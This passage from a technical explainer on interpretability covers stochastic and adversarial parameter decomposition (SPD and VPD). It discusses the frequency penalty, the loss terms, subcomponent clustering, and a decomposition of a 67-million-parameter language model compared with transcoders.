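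For models with unknown mechanisms, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a few checks on the penalty's weight. On most inputs, at least some importances should reach 1, and the masked model should perform almost as well as the target. Researchers can also insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix in a language model, and see whether SPD returns it as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think the penalty's weight needs much less precise tuning than APD's k. In an idealised case with no noise and no interference from inactive mechanisms, any weight above zero would work.

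### The objection about linear maps

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that SPD seemed to do nothing useful, since each matrix on its own is a linear map. If a matrix receives more sparse features than it has dimensions, SPD returns the whole matrix, because the parts must add up to it. If the features point in independent directions, SPD finds one part for each, but ordinary linear algebra could do that too. The one-layer compressed-computation network fits this description. Its input matrix reads 100 directions from a 1,000-dimensional space and splits into 100 parts, while its output matrix receives information about 100 inputs through 50 neurons and does not split.

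The sum matters in the pentagon network, where an identity matrix in the middle receives five features in two dimensions. The five outer products add up to the identity only if each is multiplied by 0.4. For an input along f₁, 0.4·f₁f₁ᵀ then returns only 0.4 f₁, and the other four parts must supply the rest. Splitting the matrix by feature therefore requires five parts on every input, when two would be enough for the whole matrix.

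One of the paper's authors replied that SPD returns the whole map only if the network uses the matrix as one linear map. A nonlinear function after the matrix can change the answer, as in the last step of the pentagon network, which has one part to read out each feature. An input along f₁ causes false readings in the four parts for the other features. If the bias and the ReLU together eliminate these readings, removing any of those four parts leaves the final output unchanged. Five parts can then coexist in two dimensions, with one in use at a time. If there is no such function and the network treats all five features alike, the author argued, dividing the map among them would be a mistake.

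The reader was not satisfied, and worried especially about the output matrices of the neuron layers in transformers, the standard architecture for language models. These matrices write into a pathway that leads straight to the model's output, with no ReLU directly after them. The author expected that networks often do use them as a single linear map, because giving each computation its own route back would add a lot of noise. He admitted that he had assumed the opposite in earlier theoretical work. If networks do use an output matrix as a single map, a result that leaves it whole would be correct, but would tell a researcher little about the separate computations passing through it.

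The reader also doubted that SPD could ever split a matrix into more parts than its larger dimension. The author saw nothing to prevent it but conceded that none of the paper's toy networks showed it directly. The pentagon's 2-by-5 matrix, for instance, splits into five parts, which is more than its rank but no more than its larger dimension. He mentioned a matrix in a tiny language model that had split into far more parts, but called the result very preliminary. He also agreed that, given the later findings about it, the compressed-computation network was a poorer test than he had hoped. The objection shows that the 2025 toy results provide little evidence about the case SPD was designed for, in which a nonlinear function separates many overlapping computations, but it doesn't reveal an error in the method.

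### From toy networks to transformers

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, November 2025) adapted SPD to transformers. The original predictors process one position at a time, so they cannot account for how the rest of the text uses that position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for predicting what follows "manager", but if both have the same activations, the original predictor must give them the same importance. Christensen and Smith added a minimal attention layer before the predictors so that the predictions could take other positions into account.

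They first decomposed a toy transformer with two attention layers, each with one head, and no other layers. In each 64-token input, a special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the first occurrence. The expected solution is an induction head. The first layer adds information about the previous token to each position. In the second layer, the final position attends to the token that followed the first special token and copies it.

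Each attention head has query and key matrices, which determine which positions it attends to, and a value matrix, which determines what information it passes on from them. With 100 subcomponents available per matrix, SPD used only one in each of the first layer's query, key and value matrices and the second layer's query and key matrices. These subcomponents were important almost exclusively at the positions where the expected mechanism needs them. The second layer's value matrix used 11, about five of them at a time. Christensen and Smith think it needs more because it must carry the identity of one of 128 tokens, which a single direction cannot do clearly.

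Replacing the target model's weights with the subcomponents that SPD marked as important barely changed the output (KL divergence of about 0.0001). The attention patterns matched less closely, with an average KL divergence of 0.002 in the second layer and 0.385 in the first. Training used only the prediction of the last token, so the first layer could differ from the target at positions that do not affect that prediction. The published average does not show whether this explains all of the difference.

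Christensen and Smith then applied SPD to GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model, using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little data, a decomposition can reproduce the model's outputs through a shortcut that the model doesn't use. For example, a few subcomponents in the last layer could produce the right answer directly, while all the others have an importance of zero. To prevent this, Christensen and Smith added reconstruction losses that replace only a random selection of layers and keep the target's own weights in the rest. A shortcut then has to work alongside the original weights, which it may fail to do.

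The two sentences used 96 subcomponents. In the first layer's neurons, one subcomponent was important only for "obe" (part of "Kobe"), one only for "Bryant" and one only for "Woods". Christensen and Smith suppressed these subcomponents' directions in the original GPT-2 weights. Suppressing the "Woods" direction greatly reduced the probability of "golf". The probability of "basketball" fell most when they suppressed both the "obe" and "Bryant" directions. Each edit had little effect on the other sentence or on a set of 100 unrelated facts. After the golf edit, the model still named Tiger Woods when prompted for golf's most famous athlete.

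This is good evidence that SPD can find narrow directions that matter for a particular prediction, but weaker evidence that the facts are stored there. Christensen and Smith cite earlier work showing that one can edit a fact in a layer that does not store it. The count of 96 also does not mean that the rest of the model is inactive. An attention head with no active query or key subcomponents still operates, but spreads its attention evenly over the text.

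A larger gap is that two sentences cannot show which subcomponents the model needs for ordinary text, or how often it needs them. Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that nobody had yet measured how well SPD decompositions of language models hold up when the masks are chosen to do damage. Christensen and Smith describe their evaluation as qualitative and task-specific, and note that the right decomposition is hard to establish even for small transformers.

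## The frequency penalty: separating jobs that share one part

A subcomponent can do several jobs even though SPD limits it to rank one. In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues added a further preference for simplicity, the frequency penalty, in adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the successor to SPD that they applied to a language model. It penalizes each use of a subcomponent more heavily the more often that subcomponent is needed.

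### Several circuits in one outer product

Suppose a circuit, meaning a small piece of the network's computation, writes u whenever the input contains v₁. An unrelated circuit writes the same u whenever the input contains v₂. Adding their matrices gives

u·v₁ᵀ + u·v₂ᵀ = u·(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ

If two circuits share a write direction or a read direction, their sum is also an outer product, so a single subcomponent can replace both without any error. For a shared read direction v, u₁·vᵀ + u₂·vᵀ = (u₁ + u₂)·vᵀ.

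Bushnaq and colleagues found subcomponents in some of their decompositions that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the reading V·a was strongly positive or strongly negative. For example, if v₁ and v₂ are orthogonal unit vectors, the subcomponent u·(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ writes u on an input along v₁ and −u on an input along v₂. The inputs that need this subcomponent would be two kinds of text with nothing in common.

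Many more than two circuits can fuse. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a network that has 64 rank-one circuits in layers of 21 neurons and runs one circuit at a time. The design comes from *Ping pong computation in superposition*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the version with 64 circuits, eight neurons in each layer serve as memory. Each circuit has an origin and a target among these eight positions, and its signal bounces back and forth between the two as it passes through the layers. The other neurons encode which pair is in use, and they push the unused memory neurons so far below zero that the ReLU silences them. Eight origins and eight targets make 64 pairs, hence 64 circuits. (By the post's formula, 19 neurons per layer would be enough.)

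In the part of the weight matrix that connects the memory neurons, each circuit occupies one entry, in the column of its origin and the row of its target. The eight circuits with the same target fill one row, and a matrix with a single non-zero row has rank one. Eight subcomponents, one per row, therefore reproduce all 64 circuits.

The importance penalty, which grows with the number of subcomponents an input needs, gives no reason to separate the circuits. Only one circuit runs at a time, so every input needs exactly one subcomponent whether there are eight or 64. Grouping the circuits by column instead of by row would give the same penalty. When two circuits sometimes run together, fusing them even lowers the penalty, because an input that uses both then needs one subcomponent instead of two.

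Random ablation doesn't separate them either. When an input needs only the circuit that reads v₁, the fused subcomponent isn't ablated, so the circuit that reads v₂ also stays intact, as in the target model. Splitting them would allow the second circuit to be ablated, which could add a little error if the input has even a small component along v₂. The reconstruction losses therefore don't favor splitting them and may slightly penalize it.

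### A price that rises with use

To compute the frequency penalty, VPD adds up a subcomponent's causal importances, each raised to the power p, over all N positions in a training batch. If every importance is 0 or 1, this sum s is simply the number of positions that need the subcomponent. The training code combines the two penalties in one formula:

L = (1/N) Σ_c [ s_c + β · s_c · log₂(1 + s_c) ]

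The first s_c is the importance penalty, and the second term is the frequency penalty. β weights the frequency penalty relative to the importance penalty, and Bushnaq and colleagues set it to 0.5. Each use of a subcomponent adds 1 + β·log₂(1 + s) to the total penalty, an amount that rises slowly with s. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the frequency penalty would become a reward for subcomponents with s below 1.

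Suppose a batch has 1,000 positions and two circuits are each needed on 100 of them, never together. These figures are invented to illustrate the formula and do not come from an experiment:

| | One fused subcomponent, s = 200 | Two subcomponents, s = 100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Importance penalty | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Frequency penalty | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Combined, with β = 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The importance penalty is the same either way, so the reduction comes entirely from the logarithm. Halving s lowers log₂(1 + s) by almost exactly 1, which reduces the penalty for each use by β. In the network with 64 circuits, separating the groups of eight would reduce the penalty by about 3β per use, since each subcomponent would be needed one eighth as often.

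The advantage of splitting shrinks if the two circuits are sometimes active at the same positions. If they overlap on n positions, the fused subcomponent is needed on only 200 − n positions, while the two separate ones are still used 200 times in total. At β = 0.5, splitting no longer lowers the total penalty once the overlap reaches about 18 positions. A larger β raises this limit only slightly. It would be about 22 even if the importance penalty were removed.

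Breaking a single circuit into two copies would still double the cost, as it does under the importance penalty alone.

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted a penalty that grows only slightly faster than in proportion to use. A square would have been much harsher. In a batch of 32,768 positions, the size they used (64 texts of 512 tokens), charging s² would make each use of a subcomponent needed everywhere 32,768 times as expensive as the single use of one needed once. With the logarithm and β = 0.5, the ratio is less than six:

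| Subcomponent needed on | s | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|
| one position in the batch | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 position in 1,000 | 33 | 3.5 |
| 1 position in 10 | 3,277 | 6.8 |
| every position | 32,768 | 8.5 |

However, s is a count, not a proportion, so the penalty depends on the batch size. Doubling the batch doubles s for a subcomponent that is needed equally often, which adds β to the penalty for each use. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to a stronger importance penalty. The reduction from a split stays about the same, but each use adds a larger penalty, so splitting lowers the total only when the circuits overlap less. If the two circuits are each needed on a tenth of the positions, as before, splitting stops lowering the total at an overlap of about 18% in the batch of 1,000 and about 12% in the batch of 32,768. Anyone who changes the batch size may therefore have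 to adjust the coefficients to get the same decomposition.

The batch size also limits which circuits the penalty can separate. If only one of two fused circuits occurs in a batch, s is the same for the fused subcomponent as it would be for that circuit alone, so splitting them would not lower the penalty. Two circuits that are each needed once in a million positions would rarely appear in the same batch of 32,768, so the penalty would do almost nothing to separate them.

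A harder problem is that the formula cannot distinguish two unrelated circuits from two cases of one general rule, because it depends only on when subcomponents are needed. Suppose a subcomponent responds to any of eight pronouns, and each pronoun has its own direction in the activations. VPD could replace it with eight subcomponents, one per pronoun, provided that for each pronoun the other seven could be removed without harm. Each would be needed less often, so the penalty would fall, even though a researcher might have preferred a single pronoun detector.

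A commenter on *[Linkpost] Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the work's Alignment Forum announcement, guessed that the circuits most worth interpreting are useful on many tokens. If so, the penalty's preference for rarely needed subcomponents could be a drawback. The reconstruction losses still preserve frequently needed subcomponents whose removal does serious damage. But at β = 0.5 and the batch size above, one extra use adds about five times as much to the combined penalty for a subcomponent needed everywhere as for one needed once per batch. Removing the common subcomponent at a position must therefore do about five times as much damage before training marks it as needed there.

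### The full loss

VPD's loss has five terms. The coefficients are those for the 67-million-weight language model:

| Term | Purpose | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | keep the output right when an optimiser chooses damaging masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | keep the output right under random masks | 0.5 |
| Importance penalty | make each position need few subcomponents | 0.0002 |
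| Frequency penalty | separate circuits that share a subcomponent | 0.0001 |
| Remainder penalty | make the subcomponents add up to the target weights | 10,000,000 |

The remainder is the difference between a target matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. VPD treats it as an extra component, so the parts always add up exactly to the target matrix. VPD fixes the remainder's causal importance at zero, so random and adversarial masks can remove any share of it. In principle, these ablations should make the remainder irrelevant to the output. But the reconstruction losses never reach zero in practice, and the remainder can have a rank above one and so hide a complicated computation. VPD therefore also penalises the mean square of the remainder's entries.

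The coefficient is so large because that mean square is tiny, only 0.0000024 at the end of training. With that coefficient, the remainder penalty contributed about 24 of a total loss of 24.6. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the coefficient's exact value hardly mattered as long as it was large enough. They suggest raising it tenfold at a time until all the subcomponents together reproduce the output almost perfectly.

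The two reconstruction losses have equal weight because each makes up for a weakness of the other. Adversarial masks find damaging combinations that random masks miss, but training on adversarial masks alone could stall early or reduce accuracy under typical ablations.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later paper on parameter decomposition, divides the loss into terms for matching the weights, for ablation and for sparsity. Its sparsity term depends only on the causal importances. The frequency penalty does too, so it belongs with sparsity, although Bushnaq and colleagues introduce it as a way to make subcomponents simpler. Because the penalty is not computed directly from U or V, it relies on the assumption that a subcomponent needed on fewer inputs is simpler. This assumption holds for the 64-circuit network, but a rarely needed subcomponent could still take part in a complicated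 computation through the nonlinear functions after it.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Bushnaq and colleagues say they found the form of the penalty largely by trial and error, but they also justify it in terms of description length. A computer stores the numbers in U and V with limited precision. With b bits, the rounding error δ is about a₁·2⁻ᵇ, where a₁ is a constant, so each extra bit halves the error.

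Assume that this error does no harm on positions where the subcomponent is unneeded. On each position that needs it, assume that the error raises the KL divergence from the target model's output by about a₂·δⁿ, where a₂ is another constant and n is a whole number. Over a batch, the total harm is s·a₂·δⁿ. To keep it below a fixed limit ε, the number of bits must satisfy

b > (1/n)·log₂(s) + (log₂(a₂) − log₂(ε))/n + log₂(a₁)

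Only the first term depends on how often the subcomponent is needed. If n = 2, which is the usual case when the decomposition starts from a perfect match, a subcomponent needed four times as often requires one more bit for each of its numbers. A description of what the network uses on every position includes the subcomponent s times, so the total contains a term proportional to s·log₂(s), which is the frequency penalty without the added 1. The remaining terms are constants multiplied by s, like the importance penalty.

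The assumption of equal sensitivity is unrealistic, since an error in one subcomponent can affect the output much more than an equal error in another. With n = 2, a subcomponent that is 100 times as sensitive needs 3.3 more bits, the same increase as for one used 100 times as often. The penalty doesn't account for sensitivity, but the argument for splitting still holds if the pieces are as sensitive as the fused subcomponent, because the extra bits are then the same before and after the split.

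The assumption that rounding does no harm where a subcomponent is unneeded is more doubtful. Bushnaq and colleagues assume an error along the subcomponent's own direction in weight space, which would only make it slightly stronger or weaker. The ablation losses already train the network to tolerate that on positions where the subcomponent is unneeded. But rounding the entries of U and V also rotates them slightly, and a rotated V responds to some inputs that the exact V would not. Suppose the resulting harm on an unneeded position is a thousandth of the harm on a needed one. Across 32,768 positions, it adds up to the harm from about 33 needed positions. This hardly matters for a subcomponent needed 3,000 times, but it would determine the precision required for one needed five times. In that case, the derivation underestimates the bits that rare subcomponents require and overestimates the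 benefit of making them rarer still.

The argument's method of counting bits is also open to question. It sets each subcomponent's precision once for the whole batch, but counts those bits again for every input that uses the subcomponent. Someone who received all the subcomponents in advance would need those bits only once, while someone who received the description of a single input would need only enough precision for that input, however often the subcomponent was used elsewhere. The term s·log₂(s) appears only if one combines the shared precision with repeated counting. This combination may be a reasonable measure of how much a researcher must inspect per input, but minimum description length does not require it.

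The derivation also does not give a value for β, because it leaves a₁, a₂, n and ε unknown. Bushnaq and colleagues say they are not confident that the penalty is the best choice. They regard it as a remedy for one way that rank fails to measure simplicity, and think there may be other ways it fails that they haven't found.

### Tuning the penalty

The exponent p affects both penalties because both use the same sum s. A low p fits the description-length argument because it comes close to counting uses, but training is much easier with a high p. VPD therefore lowers p steadily from 2 to 0.4 over the whole training run, which took 400,000 steps for the language model.

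If a subcomponent had an importance of 0.01 on 1,000 positions, s would rise from 0.1 at the start of the run to about 158 at the end. The frequency penalty therefore mostly affects clearly needed subcomponents early in training. Later it also penalizes many faint uses and pushes small importances harder toward exactly zero. The number of subcomponents with an importance above zero usually starts high and falls throughout the run, so Bushnaq and colleagues recommend the value of the importance penalty as a better early sign than this count of how sparse the result will be.

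For other models, they suggest keeping the schedule for p and starting with a frequency coefficient of about half the importance coefficient. Raising the frequency coefficient increases the penalty on every use of a subcomponent, so the importance coefficient may have to be lowered. The importance coefficient is among the most sensitive settings. If it is too high, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the output poorly, and if it is too low, too many subcomponents are active at once. If the frequency coefficient is too low, VPD tends to produce fewer subcomponents, each mixing several jobs.

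Splitting also requires spare subcomponents. The 64-circuit network needs 64 in the relevant part of the matrix, even though eight can reproduce it. Bushnaq and colleagues advise starting with more subcomponents than the matrix seems to need, up to about twice as many. After a trial run, a log-scale plot of the average importances usually shows a sharp gap between the subcomponents in use and the rest.

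The evidence that the penalty works as intended is thin. Bushnaq and colleagues trained an otherwise identical control without adversarial masks and a series of decompositions with different numbers of subcomponents, but they list no run without the frequency penalty. The statement about coefficients that are too low is therefore practical advice from their experience. They published no figures on how many two-job subcomponents the penalty eliminated or how much it reduced accuracy.

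Some subcomponents may still do two jobs after training with the penalty. The researchers used another language model to label the subcomponents of the language model they studied, and told it that positive and negative readings can correspond to two distinct roles, so they apparently still considered such cases possible. Counting these subcomponents in control runs with and without the penalty would show how much of the problem remains.

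### Joining subcomponents into components

The frequency penalty separates circuits within one matrix. The opposite task is to rejoin the pieces of a mechanism that spans several matrices or has a rank above one. Bushnaq and colleagues do this after training by grouping subcomponents into components. Their cost for a grouping into k components resembles the description length that motivated APD, summed over all positions in the data:

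cost = Σᵢ sᵢ · (log₂(k) + α · rankᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the number of positions that need component i, meaning positions where at least one of the component's subcomponents has an importance above 0.01. The number of subcomponents in component i is rankᵢ. The second term now represents the length of the description of a component's contents rather than its strengths.

For two rank-one components that are needed equally often, the merging rule from APD can be written in terms of q, the share of one component's uses that coincide with uses of the other. If k is large, merging them lowers the cost when

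α < q/(1 − q) · log₂(k)/2

With 10,000 components, log₂(k) is about 13.3. Two components should merge if α is below 6.6 when they coincide half the time, or below 60 when they coincide 90% of the time. A researcher can therefore choose the overlap at which components should merge and calculate α from it. The two circuits from the earlier example, which overlap by 10%, would stay apart for any α above about 0.74.

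Bushnaq and colleagues add the ranks of subcomponents as an approximation, which happens to stop clustering from undoing the separation made by the frequency penalty. If two subcomponents share a write direction exactly, their sum has rank one, not two. Clustering based on the true rank would always favour merging them, even if they were never needed together, because the merged component would take no longer to describe and there would be one fewer component to name.

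The search starts with each subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. At each step, the algorithm ranks all possible merges by how much they lower the cost and picks one at random, with a strong preference for the best few, because always choosing the best merge could leave the search stuck in a poor grouping. Merging continues until one group is left, and the researchers then use the grouping from the point where further merges stopped lowering the cost.

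The method detects connections only between subcomponents needed at the same position in the text. In an attention layer, a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent may belong to one mechanism but never be needed at the same position, so the method would miss their connection. Bushnaq and colleagues also did not tune α carefully. They rarely used clustering in their analysis because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own.

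Clustering after training also means that VPD masks every subcomponent separately during training, even if two of them will later form one component. The subcomponents must therefore withstand combinations of ablations that nobody would apply to the finished component. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know whether this causes serious problems, but they suggest that future methods could group subcomponents during training.

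Goodfire has tested whether there is a better signal for grouping subcomponents than being needed together. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten measures of similarity on 20 published decompositions of toy networks, 15 made with SPD and five with VPD. He had predicted that Fisher, a measure based on how small changes affect the network's outputs, would recover the known mechanisms best. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, Fisher scored −0.01, while grouping subcomponents by how strongly their causal importances rise together scored 0.99.

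Rounding the importances to 0 or 1 before comparing them reduced the score to 0.98 with a threshold of 0.1 and to 0.76 with a threshold of 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues use 0.01 by default, so raising the threshold or not rounding at all may improve their clustering.

Mayner then compared the unrounded importances with two other gradient-based measures on the 67-million-weight model. He divided the subcomponents into 1,024 clusters and checked how well a limited selection of clusters preserved the model's predictions. Clusters based on either alternative preserved them less well. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the selected importance-based clusters restored 99.9% of the effect on the probability of "her", while those based on the other two measures restored practically none. The alternatives disturbed unrelated predictions less, but Mayner judged that this mattered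 less than their failure to capture the behaviour.

The comparison supports grouping by causal importances, provided the importances are informative. On 27 artificial decompositions where the importances carried no information about the correct groups, grouping by them scored about 0, compared with 0.36 for Fisher. Mayner also supplied the correct number of groups for the toy networks and chose the number for the language model based on performance on held-out text, so his test does not show whether the description-length cost would stop merging at the right point.

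## A 67-million-parameter language model decomposed

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a standard transformer language model with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Each layer has six attention heads and 3,072 neurons. They trained the model on about 52 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. It is tiny by current standards, but unlike the toy networks, it learned from real text. Nobody knew beforehand which parts it should split into, so the evidence for the decomposition is indirect. It comes from how few parts the model needs, how well those parts reproduce its output, and whether a person can understand and edit them.

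### Ten thousand parts, 205 at a time

Each layer has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output) and two neuron matrices, one that feeds the neurons and one that carries their output back. VPD decomposed all 24 of these matrices, which hold 28 million of the 67 million weights. It did not decompose the other weights, which convert tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions.

The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 of them were alive, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. At a typical position in a text, 205 have an importance above zero:

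| Layer | Available | Alive | Needed per position | Share of alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

Even if all 205 subcomponents came from the neuron matrices, where subcomponents are largest, their U and V vectors would contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, under 3% of the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed.

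The totals give little evidence of whether any matrix splits into more parts than it has dimensions, which is the case SPD was designed for. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, and the average matrix has 416 alive subcomponents. In layer 1, the query matrix has 15, the key matrix 48, the value matrix 226, the output matrix 97 and the two neuron matrices 462 together, so none has more subcomponents than its maximum possible rank. A matrix in layer 0 or layer 3 might, but the averages don't show whether one does, so the 2025 objection about linear maps remains open.

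SPD predicted each subcomponent's causal importance with a tiny network that took a single number as input. For the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues trained one eight-layer transformer that receives the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position, including later positions, and predicts all 38,912 importances together. Its dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the target model has. The predictor's size doesn't make the subcomponents more complicated, but a researcher who wants to know which 205 of them matter at a given position in a new text must run a network much larger than the one under study, and the decomposition doesn't explain that network's predictions.

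### Accuracy under different masks

If the predictor is right, removing the parts it marks as unneeded should barely affect the model's predictions. The test compares the model's cross-entropy on held-out text under several kinds of mask, all of which leave out the remainder.

| What stays in the model | Cross-entropy | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, unchanged | 2.71 | 100% |
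| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random share of the unneeded ones | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each one multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A cross-entropy of 2.71 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 6.7% for the actual next token. At 2.94 the probability is 5.3%, and at 3.02 it is 4.9%.

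The last column converts each loss into the percentage of the target model's training at which the target had the same loss. The target trained for 100,000 steps, so a score of 11.8% means that the model with only its needed parts predicts text about as well as the target did after 11,800 steps. Near the top of the scale, small increases in loss lower the score sharply because the learning curve is almost flat. The last 18% of training improved the loss by only about 0.01, so a decomposition with a loss 0.01 higher than the fully trained target's would score about 82%.

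Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one other published figure, 10% for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. VPD scores 8% to 27% while replacing nearly the whole network. This looks favourable, but the two models differ enormously in size, and the comparison assumes both used their training compute about equally well, as the researchers point out.

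With random masks, which keep half of each unneeded subcomponent on average, the loss is 2.84. Removing the unneeded subcomponents completely raises it to 2.94, so together they still contribute something to the predictions. Masks optimised to increase the loss raise it far more.

VPD never trains on complete removal alone, so the scores of 8% to 12% come from a condition it didn't optimise directly. They are still low enough that an explanation based only on the needed parts describes a noticeably worse language model than the original. Bushnaq and colleagues say that adding complete removal to the training loss would make near-perfect scores easy to reach, but the result could resemble the lookup table, which also passes that test.

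### The comparison with transcoders

To compare VPD with established methods, the team also trained transcoders on the same model. A per-layer transcoder approximates the output of the neurons in one layer. A cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones. The researchers replaced the neuron computations of all four layers at once and measured how much cross-entropy rose.

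Active parts are hard to count fairly because they differ between methods. A VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, and each layer of neurons has two matrices. A latent, the unit of a per-layer transcoder, reads one vector of 768 numbers and writes another, while a VPD subcomponent of a neuron matrix needs 3,840 numbers. The researchers therefore used three counts: active parts per matrix or transcoder, active parts per reconstructed layer output, and total weights in the active parts. By all three, VPD lost less accuracy than either kind of transcoder at the same level of sparsity.

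This first comparison used each method's standard training. Transcoders are normally trained to reproduce the activations of their own layer, whereas VPD is trained to reproduce the model's final output, which is also what the test measures. The transcoders were also trained on only 500 million tokens of text, compared with about 13 billion for VPD.

A second comparison removed the difference in objective. The researchers trained new transcoders to match the model's final output and tested them in three set-ups. In the first, each transcoder reads activations that the earlier replacements have already altered, so errors pass from layer to layer. In the second, every transcoder reads the clean activations of the original model. In the third, only one layer at a time has a replacement. The per-layer transcoders raised the cross-entropy by these amounts:

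| Trained with | Tested the same way | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Errors passed on | as little as 0.32 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Clean inputs | as little as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| One layer replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |

VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 across the three set-ups. VPD no longer dominated, because transcoders could do better when tested in the set-up they were trained in. With 16 active latents per layer, for example, the clean-input transcoders raised the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But most transcoders failed badly when the set-up changed. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern.

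Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of learning what each layer computes. A transcoder that corrects for a particular error from the layer below will introduce a new error when that one is absent. VPD allows less of this compensation because every masked version of the network uses the original architecture and a subset of the original computations.

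VPD's stability probably comes partly from its training. At every step, VPD masks a random selection of the 24 matrices and leaves the rest unmasked, so its training conditions are much like those of all three tests. The comparison didn't include a transcoder trained on a mixture of set-ups, which might also have been more stable.

Two of VPD's loss figures seem inconsistent. Keeping only the needed subcomponents in all 24 matrices raises the loss by 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94. Doing this in the neuron matrices alone should raise the loss less, but in the transcoder comparison the rise is at least 0.32. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is safer not to compare figures from the two tests.

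### Can a reader tell what a part does?

Many subcomponents respond to recognisable kinds of text. In layer 1, one subcomponent of the key matrix matters on the word "it" and another on newlines and end-of-text markers. One in the value matrix matters on conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but". It is easy to find a few such examples among 10,000 subcomponents, so Bushnaq and colleagues also ran a test called intruder detection, in which they gave a language model several texts on which a subcomponent is active and one on which it isn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. The task is easier when the active texts have more in common. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

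VPD does much better when a subcomponent counts as active only if its importance exceeds 0.1 than when any importance above zero counts. At the 0.1 threshold, its subcomponents score about as well as the latents of standard transcoders and better than those of transcoders trained on the final output.

The researchers defend the threshold by noting that setting all importances of 0.1 or less to zero raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95, so these small importances contribute very little to the model's predictions. The transcoders in the comparison also have a cut-off, since they keep only their strongest activations in each batch. Still, the figure of 205 subcomponents per position includes those with small importances, while the good interpretability scores exclude them.

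Coherent examples also don't guarantee that a subcomponent has only one function. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the language model that labelled the subcomponents, saw up to 30 passages for each of the 10,000 most frequently needed ones. For some, it found no clear pattern and gave labels such as "heterogeneous subcomponent / lack of clear pattern". Other labels missed patterns that the researchers saw themselves, such as two query subcomponents responding mainly to the position just after the first token of a text. One subcomponent in layer 0 matters for female names and words about women but also in scientific writing, so the frequency penalty evidently did not separate all unrelated functions.

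### More room, but no more parts

Larger transcoders tend to divide broad latents into narrower ones, which is known as feature splitting. The number of latents then depends as much on the transcoder size the experimenter chooses as on the target model. VPD should resist feature splitting because random masks penalise extra near-copies of a mechanism, just as they rule out the lookup table.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by repeating the decomposition with half, twice and four times the original number of available subcomponents. The number alive stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in all four runs, and sparsity and accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers report that the number alive also stayed flat in every other model they have decomposed with SPD or VPD. In the transcoders, the number of alive latents grew roughly in proportion to transcoder size as that size increased from about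 4,000 to 32,000.

The main run is also in the capacity test, but its count there is lower than the 9,972 given elsewhere because the two counts define "alive" differently. The count of 9,972 requires an average importance above one in a million, while the capacity test requires a subcomponent to be active at least once per million tokens. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.001 on one position in a hundred has an average importance of ten in a million, so it meets the first definition. It meets the second only if an importance of 0.001 counts as activity.

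The two definitions don't fully explain the gap. An importance can't exceed 1, so a subcomponent whose average is above one in a million must have a value above zero on more than one position in a million. If any value above zero counted as activity, the second count would be at least as high as the first on the same data. The capacity test must therefore have used a higher threshold for activity, different data or a narrower set of subcomponents, but the paper doesn't specify which. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that tiny, meaningless activations make such thresholds hard to choose.

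A second test checked directly for splitting. For each part in a small run, the researchers counted the parts in a larger run whose write directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its own. For one per-layer transcoder, 57% of the latents had more than one match in a version eight times as large. Only 2.7% of subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest, which also had eight times the capacity.

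This contrast is weaker evidence than it appears, because a low share of multiple matches is good evidence against splitting only if most parts have at least one match. VPD runs that differ only in their random seed have an average best match of 0.48 between write directions, so many subcomponents probably don't have even one match above 0.5 in another run, let alone two. The flat count of alive subcomponents is therefore better evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting.

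### One attention behaviour in several heads

Transcoders replace neuron layers and do not readily apply to attention, where a single behaviour may involve several heads. VPD decomposes attention matrices the same way as other weight matrices. The query matrix of layer 1, for example, contains the stacked weights of all six heads, so a rank-one subcomponent has one read direction shared by all six heads and a write vector with six sections, one for each head.

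This makes it possible to divide up an attention score. In each head, the score between a current position t and an earlier position s is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

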